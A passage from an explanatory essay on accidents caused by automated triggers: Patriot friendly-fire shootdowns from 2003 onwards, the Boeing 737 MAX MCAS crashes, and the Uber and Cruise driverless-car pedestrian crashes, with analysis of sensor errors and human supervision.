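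| Anti-radiation missile | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 2 |

Iraq was firing ballistic missiles. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriots engaged nine of them and did not fire at six others because of where they were going to land. The anti-radiation profile led to only one engagement, which was mistaken. A single case cannot establish an error rate, but this one is consistent with a profile that had almost no real targets to match.

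The Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reports that no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, asked the newspaper why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all when almost anything in the sky had to be American or British. But the system presented both jets to its operators as missiles, so an order to leave aircraft alone would have saved neither. Coyle more usefully suggested that Patriots needed much more restrictive rules for firing if they could not tell a missile from an aircraft.

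The absence of Iraqi aircraft was still useful information, because most anti-radiation missiles are launched from aircraft. As in the earlier example of a weapon in busy traffic, a match is weak evidence of a real target when real targets are very rare. However, a crew in the first days of the war could not have known that Iraq's air force would stay on the ground throughout the war.

*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis (McCarthy, 2013), summarises figures from the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. Coalition aircraft flew more than 41,000 sorties over more than 60 Patriot units, so the units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. With two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to produce two mistakes. The board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to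 1. If one friendly transponder in 100 fails to answer, about 40 of those 4,000 friendly objects will be silent, along with the one enemy, so about 40 of every 41 silent objects are friendly. The board also noted that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many exercises before the war without anyone finding a robust fix.

### The F/A-18 and the false track

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any Patriot fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could fire until someone switched its launcher to ready.

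On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* from near Karbala in central Iraq. By Hawley's account, the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later traced to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The officer in charge at battalion level, intending only to prepare, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He either did not know that the batteries below him were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure, and the first launcher to become ready fired by itself because of that mode.

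The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile that turns on its own seeker as it nears the target. There was no ballistic missile for the seeker to find, but White's jet was nearby, and the PAC-3 hit it. A second sensor had taken over from the one used to justify the shot, much as happened with the HARMs that switched to American radars in 1991.

The official account differs slightly from Hawley's. In Central Command's summary, as described in a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and a coordination centre then designated its path a missile track. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that two batteries made this mistake and that soldiers violated standard launch procedures. The summary does not explain why the batteries misidentified the jet. Both accounts could be true if the false track lay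 close to the jet's path, but they involve different faults. In the official account the batteries misclassified a real object, whereas Hawley describes a trigger going off when no object was there.

Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter who was in a Patriot command post during the war, described "spurious targets" in an interview that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Some of the supposed ballistic missiles did not exist, and others were American aircraft. He remembered a technician from Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, running in and shouting at the crew not to shoot.

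Hawley does not explain how the interference produced a track, but a simple model shows one way two working radars could create a false target. A radar that picks up pulses from a neighbouring radar may treat them as echoes of its own. Suppose the first radar sends a pulse every millisecond and the neighbour's interval is longer by δ. Each stray pulse then arrives δ later in the first radar's cycle than the one before, so the false target appears to move away by cδ/2 per pulse, where c is the speed of light. If δ is 10 nanoseconds, that is 1.5 metres per pulse, or 1,500 metres per second, a plausible speed for a short-range ballistic missile. If the neighbour's interval were slightly shorter than a millisecond, the target would appear to approach. The model is only an illustration, because a Patriot radar varies its pulses in more complicated ways.

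The standby rule deserves some of the blame. It was meant to add human control, but it changed the effect of the command to ready a launcher. In semi-automatic mode, that command only prepares the launcher, but under the new rule it allowed the system to fire at whatever the computer had already selected. The Army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer for not ending the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this unfair and an example of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

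### What Hawley found about supervision

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay alert at the right time. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley's team put most of the blame on decisions others had made years before. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, without checking whether they could handle it. Operational tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified objects, but developers did not fully fix the problem, and the information did not reach the training courses. The Army assumed operators would catch the errors but never tested that assumption. Training consisted largely of routine drills, and units often gave key posts to inexperienced soldiers.

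People are also generally bad at supervising a machine that is nearly always right. They become less attentive and lose track of what is going on, but when something unusual happens, they need to understand the whole situation within seconds. Hawley had written much of this in a 1992 paper, and a member of the Army's investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything that happened to the Patriot in 2003.

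He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. This makes it harder to define a trigger as something that acts without a further human decision. According to the British inquiry, people decided to fire at the Tornado. But if operators have learned to accept whatever symbol the computer shows, their decision adds a delay and very little judgement, and the computer's classification is effectively the trigger.

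### Tighter criteria or better supervision

The British inquiry wanted the anti-radiation criteria to be "much tauter" and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Hawley's team recommended giving soldiers real control over decisions to fire and developing much more expert crews. The inquiry also criticised Patriot training, and Hawley also wanted changes to the machine. Tighter criteria would reduce the number of objects that match, while greater human control relies on crews to catch the false matches that still occur.

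Tighter criteria would probably have saved the Tornado, but the ministry's summary gives no figures, and an Iraqi missile diving towards a radar might also have looked something like a descending jet. Criteria strict enough to exclude the jet might therefore have caused the battery to miss a weapon that intelligence officers did not know about. In 2003 this would have done little harm, because American Patriots did not engage a single real anti-radiation missile.

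The same change would not have protected the F/A-18, because the false track matched the profile of a ballistic missile. Tightening that profile too would have been much harder, because the criteria had to accept the ballistic missiles Iraq was firing, and interference can produce a track very similar to a real missile's.

Hawley's remedy is stronger in the case of the F/A-18, because an officer who fully understood the automatic mode would not have ordered launchers to ready while he was still deciding. The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe to prevent this confusion. According to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), it replaces the standby trick and requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. That would have stopped the accidental launch, but not a deliberate one by an officer who believed the false missile was real.

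It is less clear that better supervision would have saved the Tornado. An expert crew might have wondered why an anti-radiation missile would be arriving from a direction full of returning aircraft, and waited a little longer. But they would still have seen the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, received no IFF reply and had no data link to headquarters. A reliable transponder or a working link would have helped more than a better operator. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command suggested an IFF check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure.

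Hawley's evidence also suggests that his remedy is hard to carry out. When the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006, friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still frequent. In 2017 he reported that they still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script, and that the Army had not substantially lengthened its training. He calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects. He would keep automatic operation, because people could not cope with a large salvo of ballistic missiles without it, but he wants crews to learn by experience when to trust the system and when to check it.

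After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force took a blunter approach and barred Patriots from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This rule would have prevented both shootdowns if the Air Force had recognised the aircraft, but a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so this drawback never became apparent.

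### The Red Sea and Kuwait

In December 2024 the US Navy made a mistake very similar to the one that destroyed the Tornado. The cruiser *Gettysburg* was defending the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea against drones and missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser's crew mistook two American jets for Houthi anti-ship missiles as the jets approached the carrier to land, and fired at both. The first jet's crew ejected and survived, and the missile fired at the second jet passed one or two plane lengths behind it.

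The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently, and so had Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions. The sailors on duty did not know that the IFF had failed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), based on the Navy's 152-page investigation, reports that the crew believed all friendly aircraft had already landed and had labelled the two jets "unknown". After someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", the battle watch captain took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire.

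As in 2003, a friendly aircraft was flying towards the target of enemy missiles, and the crew took its silence as a bad sign. But on the *Gettysburg* the commanding officer decided to fire, and investigators judged his decision wrong given all the information available to him. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the error to insufficient joint training, insufficient cohesion in the carrier group and a crew who did not challenge one another forcefully enough. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. These findings support Hawley on expertise, and show that having a person decide whether to fire achieves little if that person is mistaken about what is in the air. Equipment also contributed to the error. The Navy found that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, and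 it has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in their combat systems.

Much less is known about the three American F-15Es lost over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026) states that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Early accounts disagreed about the weapon. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported a general consensus that it was a Kuwaiti Patriot. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) cited a newspaper report that a single Kuwaiti fighter had fired three missiles, a claim based on three anonymous sources. Air Data News' *F-15 fighter jet crashed over Kuwait under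 unclear circumstances* says the visible damage to one jet appears to fit a missile from behind, which is consistent with the fighter account but does not prove it.

Neither government appears to have published a conclusive finding. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, lists all three as losses to friendly fire. In December, *Why modern militaries still shoot down their own aircraft* (Abraham, 2026) still called the incident an apparent case of friendly fire involving Kuwaiti air defences. If a fighter pilot fired, we can learn little from the case about stored target profiles. If a Patriot battery fired, the case is much closer to the 2003 shootdowns. The important difference is that Iranian aircraft were attacking, so nobody in Kuwait could assume that every aircraft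 overhead was friendly.

Aircraft can make the same mistake as a ground battery. On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected and survived. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports Central Command's preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The military has not yet explained how the other crew or their equipment came to identify the F-16 as a target.

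## The Boeing 737 MAX function triggered by one sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in May 2017 with an automatic function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the aircraft's nose down when one sensor gave a high reading. Accidental false readings set it off on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had left MCAS out of the Lion Air pilots' manuals, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 knew about the machine they trusted too much.

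### From a vane to the tail

A wing's angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the air coming towards it, which differs from how far the nose points above the horizon. Roughly speaking, an aircraft with its nose 10° up that is climbing along a 7° slope has an angle of attack of 3°. If it flies level with its nose still 10° up, the angle of attack is 10°. A larger angle gives more lift until the air stops following the wing and the aircraft stalls. The 737 measures the angle with two small vanes, one on each side of the forward fuselage, which turn to line up with the airflow.

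The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and further forward. The American regulator, the FAA (2020), explains that near a stall or in a tight turn these engines made the control column lighter to pull than its rules allow. Boeing corrected this with software that moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, so that the nose tends to drop and the pilot has to pull harder. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the first crash, adds that Boeing needed the MAX to handle enough like its predecessor that pilots would not need simulator training.

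In its original form, MCAS acted when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold that varied with speed. The aircraft has two flight control computers, but only one ran MCAS on any given flight, and that computer used only the angle-of-attack vane on its own side.

Once triggered, MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27° per second, up to a maximum of 2.5° at low speed, which took about nine seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, which also move the stabiliser. But using these switches reset MCAS, and if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS acted again. Each new movement started from the stabiliser's current position.

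MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 2.5° per activation, but this maximum did not limit the total movement over repeated activations. If the pilots reversed only part of each movement, the error would accumulate. For example, if they moved the stabiliser back by 1.5° after each 2.5° activation, it would end up 1° further out of position each time. The stabiliser has only 4.2° of nose-down travel from its neutral position, so if it started there, the third activation would drive it into the stop. If the pilots made only a tiny correction between activations, the second would be enough.

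On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stops any electric nose-down movement of the stabiliser. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this cutout whenever MCAS was active.

### Lion Air 610

On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left vane sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX because the captain's speed and altitude displays had been failing. The replacement read 21° too high. KNKT traced the error to a Florida repair shop, where a wrongly set switch on a test instrument had probably caused the miscalibration. An installation test should have revealed the error, but the engineer did not record the test values, and the investigators could not establish that he had done the test properly.

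On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS activated 12 times in 3 minutes and 40 seconds before the crew cut electrical power to the stabiliser with two cutout switches on the centre console. They flew on, adjusting the stabiliser by hand, and landed safely. Their report mentioned problems with airspeed and altitude but not the cutout switches. It also left out the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, which had been running throughout the flight.

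The aircraft left Jakarta the next morning as flight 610, with 189 people on board. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS ran for about ten seconds. The captain then called for the flaps to be extended again, which happened to prevent MCAS from activating, since it needed the flaps to be retracted. About two and a half minutes later, the flaps were fully retracted again and the activations resumed. The voice recorder captured no discussion of the flaps being retracted this second time.

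From then until the crash, the flight recorder shows at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up corrections by the pilots. Through the first 21 activations, the crew mostly returned the stabiliser close to its previous position. Meanwhile, the first officer searched for and read a checklist for unreliable airspeed, and air traffic controllers kept giving the crew new headings. The captain then asked the first officer to take over.

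The table shows the last minute. The stabiliser setting runs from 0 to about 17, and lower settings push the nose further down. It was 5.4 when the first of these activations began.

| Time before recording ended | MCAS nose-down command | Stabiliser setting reached | First officer's nose-up trim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 seconds | 8 seconds | 3.4 | 1 second |
| 39 seconds | 3 seconds | 2.9 | 5 seconds |
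| 27 seconds | 8 seconds | 1.3 | 2 seconds |
| 11 seconds | 4 seconds | 0.3 | 2 seconds |
| 1 second | Until the end | Not listed | None |

The first officer was also pulling on the column, eventually with a force of 103 pounds. The certification rules allow no more than 75 pounds, even for a short effort with both hands. The aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board.

At one point, the left vane read 18° and the right vane read −3°. MCAS had no access to the right vane's reading. It worked as designed on all 26 occasions, because the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the left vane's reading was high.

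### Ethiopian 302

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised procedure if the stabiliser moved by itself. This didn't prevent a second crash on 10 March 2019, when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 came down after taking off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi, killing all 157 people on board. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* records that the crew reported a flight control problem shortly before air traffic control lost contact with them. The *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) by Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS due to a false angle-of-attack reading.

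The NTSB (2022), the US accident investigator, disputed other parts of that report and published its comments itself because the Ethiopians had left them out. It concluded that the vane had broken off after hitting something, most likely a bird. It also said that blaming a lack of documentation was misleading, since Boeing had sent information about MCAS to all operators four months before the crash. The NTSB complained, too, that the Ethiopians had paid too little attention to the crew's performance, according to AIN's *NTSB Cites Major Gaps in Ethiopian Final Report on Max Crash* (2022).

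It is fair to investigate the crew's performance, but these reports describe three crews who faced false activations, and only one landed. The FAA at first took that flight as evidence that an average crew with no prior knowledge could sort out the problem. In its later review, it required that safety after a stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly pilots carry out a procedure.

A workshop error and a probable bird strike both caused wrong sensor readings that the computer labeled valid, which the FAA calls "valid erroneous" data. The 737's electronics could detect a broken circuit in a sensor, but not a vane that was bent, missing or wrongly calibrated.

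### How Boeing came to use one sensor

Aircraft makers rate each possible failure by how bad its effects would be, and the rating determines how rare the failure must be. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which by KNKT's account allows a probability of up to one in 100,000. The next level up, "hazardous", requires a probability of no more than one in 10 million and a detailed analysis of the failure's possible causes. Boeing did not have to do that analysis for a major failure, and the rules did not require a second sensor.

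By either of two estimates, the sensor easily met the reliability standard for a major failure. Boeing told KNKT of 25 stick shaker activations on 737s, mostly due to faulty angle-of-attack readings, over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours. That is about one per 10 million hours. KNKT's own estimate for the MAX, based on a single failure in a young fleet, is one per million sensor hours. KNKT concluded that one sensor would not have met the standard for a hazardous failure, though the older 737 record puts it close to that standard. The rating, which depended on what Boeing expected pilots to do, was therefore the more serious mistake.

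Boeing assumed that pilots would notice the movement, respond within three seconds and then use the trim switches to undo it completely. At the first activation on flight 610, the captain pulled the column back in less than two seconds, but this no longer stopped the stabiliser. He did not use the trim switches until MCAS had been running for ten seconds. According to The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019), the investigators told the victims' families that the assumptions about pilots matched industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong.

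The simulator tests behind the rating were also too easy. Boeing moved the stabiliser directly, without simulating a false sensor reading, so the test pilots did not face the stick shaker and conflicting displays that came with a real failure. The tests did not include repeated activations either. Engineers and test pilots had discussed those but judged them no worse than a single activation, because they assumed the pilot would undo each one.

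In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6°. In March 2016, during development, Boeing raised the maximum to 2.5° at low speeds to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall. It kept the old rating, reasoning that high speed was more dangerous and that the maximum there had barely changed, at 0.65°. This argument is reasonable for a single activation, but the larger movement left pilots much more to undo each time. Boeing told the FAA's flight testers about the change but did not update the stabiliser's safety assessment, so the FAA's flight control specialists may not have known about it.

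After the crashes, the FAA commissioned a review from an outside panel that included NASA and foreign regulators. Reuters reports that the review, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the documents submitted to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function. *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), from the aviation news service AIN, reports the panel also found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work properly, and that Boeing employees doing certification work had faced "undue pressures".

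Boeing left MCAS out of the manuals, with the FAA's agreement, partly because it did not expect crews to encounter it in normal operation. But because situations that called for MCAS were rare, as with the Patriot's profile for anti-radiation missiles, a pilot's first experience of it was more likely to be a malfunction.

### Cross-checking and limits in the redesign

The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in the United States in November 2020, after Boeing changed what triggers MCAS and what it can do once triggered.

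| Change | What it does |
|---|---|
| Both vanes must agree to within 5.5° | Narrows the trigger |
| The reading must rise from below the threshold to above it with the flaps up and autopilot off | Narrows the trigger |
| MCAS acts once per high-angle event, and the trim switches no longer reset it | Limits what follows |
| MCAS shuts off before the stabiliser moves too far for the column to counteract | Limits what follows |
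| Each flight computer checks the other's stabiliser commands | Limits what follows |

If the two vanes' readings differ by more than 5.5° for a set time, MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight. When the readings are close enough, the computer takes the middle of three values: the two readings and its previous result. For example, if the vanes read 3° and 8° and the previous result was 3°, the new result is also 3°. This limits the effect of one unsteady vane.

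Comparing two sensors can reveal that one is wrong but not which one. Switching MCAS off when they disagree therefore risks leaving it unavailable if it is needed later in the same flight. That is a good tradeoff for a function that crews rarely need, but it would be less attractive for a Patriot battery under attack.

Cross-checking also works only if the sensors do not fail in the same way. A workshop that sets one sensor 21° too high could do the same to another, and if an airline fitted both to one aircraft, their readings would match but both be wrong. The sensor's maker has since added an independent final check after repairs, and the FAA required airlines to test both sensors on every MAX before it returned to service.

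The limits on movement help even when MCAS is triggered wrongly. If a computer detects that one sensor's circuit has failed, for instance, MCAS continues with the other sensor alone, so a single false reading could again activate it. The FAA considers a second failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and any resulting activation could move the stabiliser only once, by up to 2.5°. For repeated activations, a separate limit applies to total movement, measured from the stabiliser's position when MCAS first acted, so the pilots can still hold the aircraft level with the column alone.

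Either kind of change would probably have saved flight 610. The sensors disagreed by 21°, far above the new tolerance, so MCAS would not have activated. If it had still activated but could do so only once, the captain could have corrected it without MCAS activating again five seconds later. He would still have had to deal with a rattling control column and conflicting airspeed readings.

Boeing also fixed the warning that appears when the vanes disagree, so that it works on every MAX. Boeing had intended this from the start, but because of a software error the warning worked only on planes with an optional display, which about 20% of airlines bought. Pilots now train on MCAS as well. These changes help a crew understand what is happening, but they would be a weak substitute for limits on the stabiliser.

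### Bad engineering and narrow triggers

There is much truth in the objection that MCAS was simply badly engineered and that the crashes are not evidence about narrow triggers in general. The aircraft already had a second vane, and a better design would have used it. Two accidents also cannot show how often fixed triggers cause harm, and many automatic devices with simple triggers work well for decades.

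But anyone who raises this objection accepts that a system with a simple, fixed and fully specified trigger can still be deadly. MCAS did not learn or interpret anything, and engineers could state its conditions in a sentence. If restricting what a system responds to were enough to make it safe, MCAS would have been safe. The objector must also require reliable inputs and limited effects, which go beyond having a narrow trigger.

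The stick shaker on the Lion Air aircraft relied on the same left vane as MCAS and responded to the same false reading. It ran through the whole flight to Jakarta and most of flight 610. KNKT thinks the noise may have kept the pilots from hearing the wheel that turns when the stabiliser moves. But MCAS was more dangerous because it could move the stabiliser, while the stick shaker could only shake the column.

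Because MCAS was simple, investigators could match each stabiliser movement to a known rule after the accidents, and engineers could calculate the maximum effect of the revised function. This is an advantage of fixed triggers, though Boeing could have made the same calculation before the aircraft entered service.

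## The driverless car that had no class for a person crossing mid-road

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019), as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The Patriot and MCAS accidents began with false triggers, but this one began with a missed trigger. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. Its software did not recognise a coming collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, and then delayed braking for most of the remaining time.

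### From a class to a predicted path

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of that class and the object's previous locations.

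The software normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane, and could assign a bicycle the same goal. It assigned no goal to an object in the "other" class, treated it as stationary, and ignored it unless it was already directly in the car's way. Although the software had a class for pedestrians, it assigned them a goal only near a crosswalk, so it had no goal for a person crossing elsewhere. It could still predict such a crossing from the person's observed speed, as long as it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

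This proviso mattered because the software discarded an object's history whenever it changed the object's class. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the new prediction then depended on the class alone. Without earlier positions, a computer has little data for calculating sideways speed. If each measurement of a walker's position is off by about 10 cm, two measurements a tenth of a second apart give a speed with a typical error of 1.4 metres per second, about as fast as people walk. If the measurements are two seconds apart, the error falls to 0.07 metres per second.

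The software changed Herzberg's class again and again, and never once classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
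| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the software holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; an alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | None recorded | The operator takes the steering wheel |
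| 0 | None recorded | Impact at 39 mph |

Each of these predictions is reasonable for the class in its row, since unknown objects on a road are often stationary and bicycles usually travel along lanes. But Herzberg was walking across the lanes the whole time, and the software did not predict that she would be in the car's way in any row before the last second and a half. Until it recognised the emergency, the longest it had kept her in one class was 1.1 seconds, as a bicycle, and during that time it predicted that she would turn and ride along the next lane.

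### The second without braking

Uber's engineers worried that the car would brake violently for a danger that did not exist, so they defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a deceleration that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator a chance to take over. If the danger remained, the software braked to its limit only when that would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently.

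The NTSB's figures give a rough idea of how much difference this made. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph. Police found that the car could decelerate at 9 m/s² on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had taken full effect at once. Brakes take a moment to act, so the car would probably still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

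Under Uber's limits, immediate braking would have achieved far less, more because of the limit meant to keep braking smooth than because of the cap on its strength. Deceleration could increase by only 5 m/s² per second, so reaching the 7 m/s² cap would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the car had. It would have hit Herzberg at between 30 and 35 mph. Uber later raised the smoothness limit from 5 m/s³ to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 22 mph.

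The Volvo also came with emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's system switched it off in autonomous mode because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system braked 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the variations, this slowed the car enough for her to get clear, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British laboratory, repeated the situation on a test track with a dummy and a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either missed the dummy or slowed considerably. Volvo's mass-produced system, which was allowed to brake hard, would probably have done better than the experimental system that replaced it.

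The operator was supposed to make up for this. She had a television show streaming on her phone and was looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for doing too little to keep operators from losing attention when automation usually works, which is the problem Hawley found in Patriot crews. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

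### Why the list left her out

The software's goals described where each kind of road user is supposed to go. Arizona law similarly allows pedestrians to cross only at a marked crosswalk when they are between adjacent junctions with traffic signals. But it also requires drivers to take care not to hit any pedestrian on any road, because people do cross elsewhere.

Uber knew that people crossed mid-road. Its three-week course for operators included practice with jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Yet the list of goals in its software left out jaywalkers. Relying on operators to handle them is a defensible way to run an experiment if the operators are watching the road.

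Herzberg had also taken methamphetamine, which the NTSB thought might have affected her judgement, and she stepped out in front of an approaching car. This helps explain why she was there but does little to excuse the software, because a driving system has to cope with people who make mistakes.

It is harder to say how much the list of classes itself was to blame. After the crash, Uber added crossing anywhere to the goals its software could assign to pedestrians, kept each object's history when its class changed, and let the car brake hard even if that could only soften a collision. It then ran the sensor data from the crash through the new software, which classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and began to brake with more than four seconds left. Because Uber had changed many things at once, the result doesn't show which change would have saved her. Keeping the history looks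 at least as important as adding the goal, because software that records where an object has been can detect that it is crossing the road without classifying it.

### A frontal collision recorded as a side impact

Cruise, the driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, had a car that did brake for things it could not classify. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The empty Cruise car ran over her and stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

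Cruise (2024) published an analysis of the crash by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired. The software correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian when the Nissan hit her, but recognised her only intermittently after that. Just before the Cruise car reached her, it braked because the space ahead was occupied, regardless of what was there.

After the impact, the collision software used the object's last tracked position to work out which side of the car had been hit. At that point the woman was so close to the bumper that the lidar detected only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, and the software wrongly placed her beside the car. It would have kept the car where it was after a frontal collision with a person, but for a side impact it directed the car to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but a map error had mislabelled the lane's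 edge, so after standing still for about a twentieth of a second, the car moved off to find a place to stop.

The woman's legs were in view of a side camera throughout. The car stopped because its software detected that one rear wheel was turning differently from the others and treated this as a mechanical fault. Without that check, it might have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

Exponent found that the software's intermittent classification of the pedestrian did not contribute to the decision to pull over, because after a collision the software treats every small or unclassified object as a person. The software was wrong about where she was. Removing the dependence on classes therefore solves only part of the problem, since the car still needs an accurate picture of its surroundings to choose a safe response.

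Exponent and the safety engineer Philip Koopman disagree about whether the car should have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculates that braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, when she landed in the lane, would have avoided it. Human drivers typically take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect, so Exponent concludes that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, replies that companies promote these cars on their superhuman reactions, and that this one reacted slowly for a computer. He adds that the car had been speeding up while she was still walking across its lane. Both are right about the facts. The comparison with human drivers is relevant to blame, but it is a poor guide to what the car could have done.

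Neither argument justifies letting the car move again after it hit the pedestrian. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) recommends that a car that has hit a pedestrian wait until a person at a remote centre confirms that it may move. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over by then. A waiting car blocks traffic, and San Francisco officials had already complained that Cruise's cars got in the way of emergency crews, but a blocked lane is a minor problem after a collision with a person.

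### Slowing for the unknown

The most direct engineering response to the Tempe crash is to make the car slow down for any obstacle in or near its path, even if the software cannot identify it. This turns some misses into false triggers. A car that brakes for a drifting plastic bag may be hit from behind, a danger Cruise acknowledged in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on unexpected braking. In December 2022, the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, had opened an investigation into hard braking by Cruise's cars. Rear-end collisions made up 25 of the 37 incidents recorded for Uber's test fleet before Tempe, although the records don't show how many followed needless braking.

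After Uber stopped withholding the brakes, it reported no increase in false alarms. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, however, so its experience suggests only that false alarms are manageable at low speed. A car moving that slowly has more time to check what it has detected before it must brake hard.

### Restricting where the car may drive

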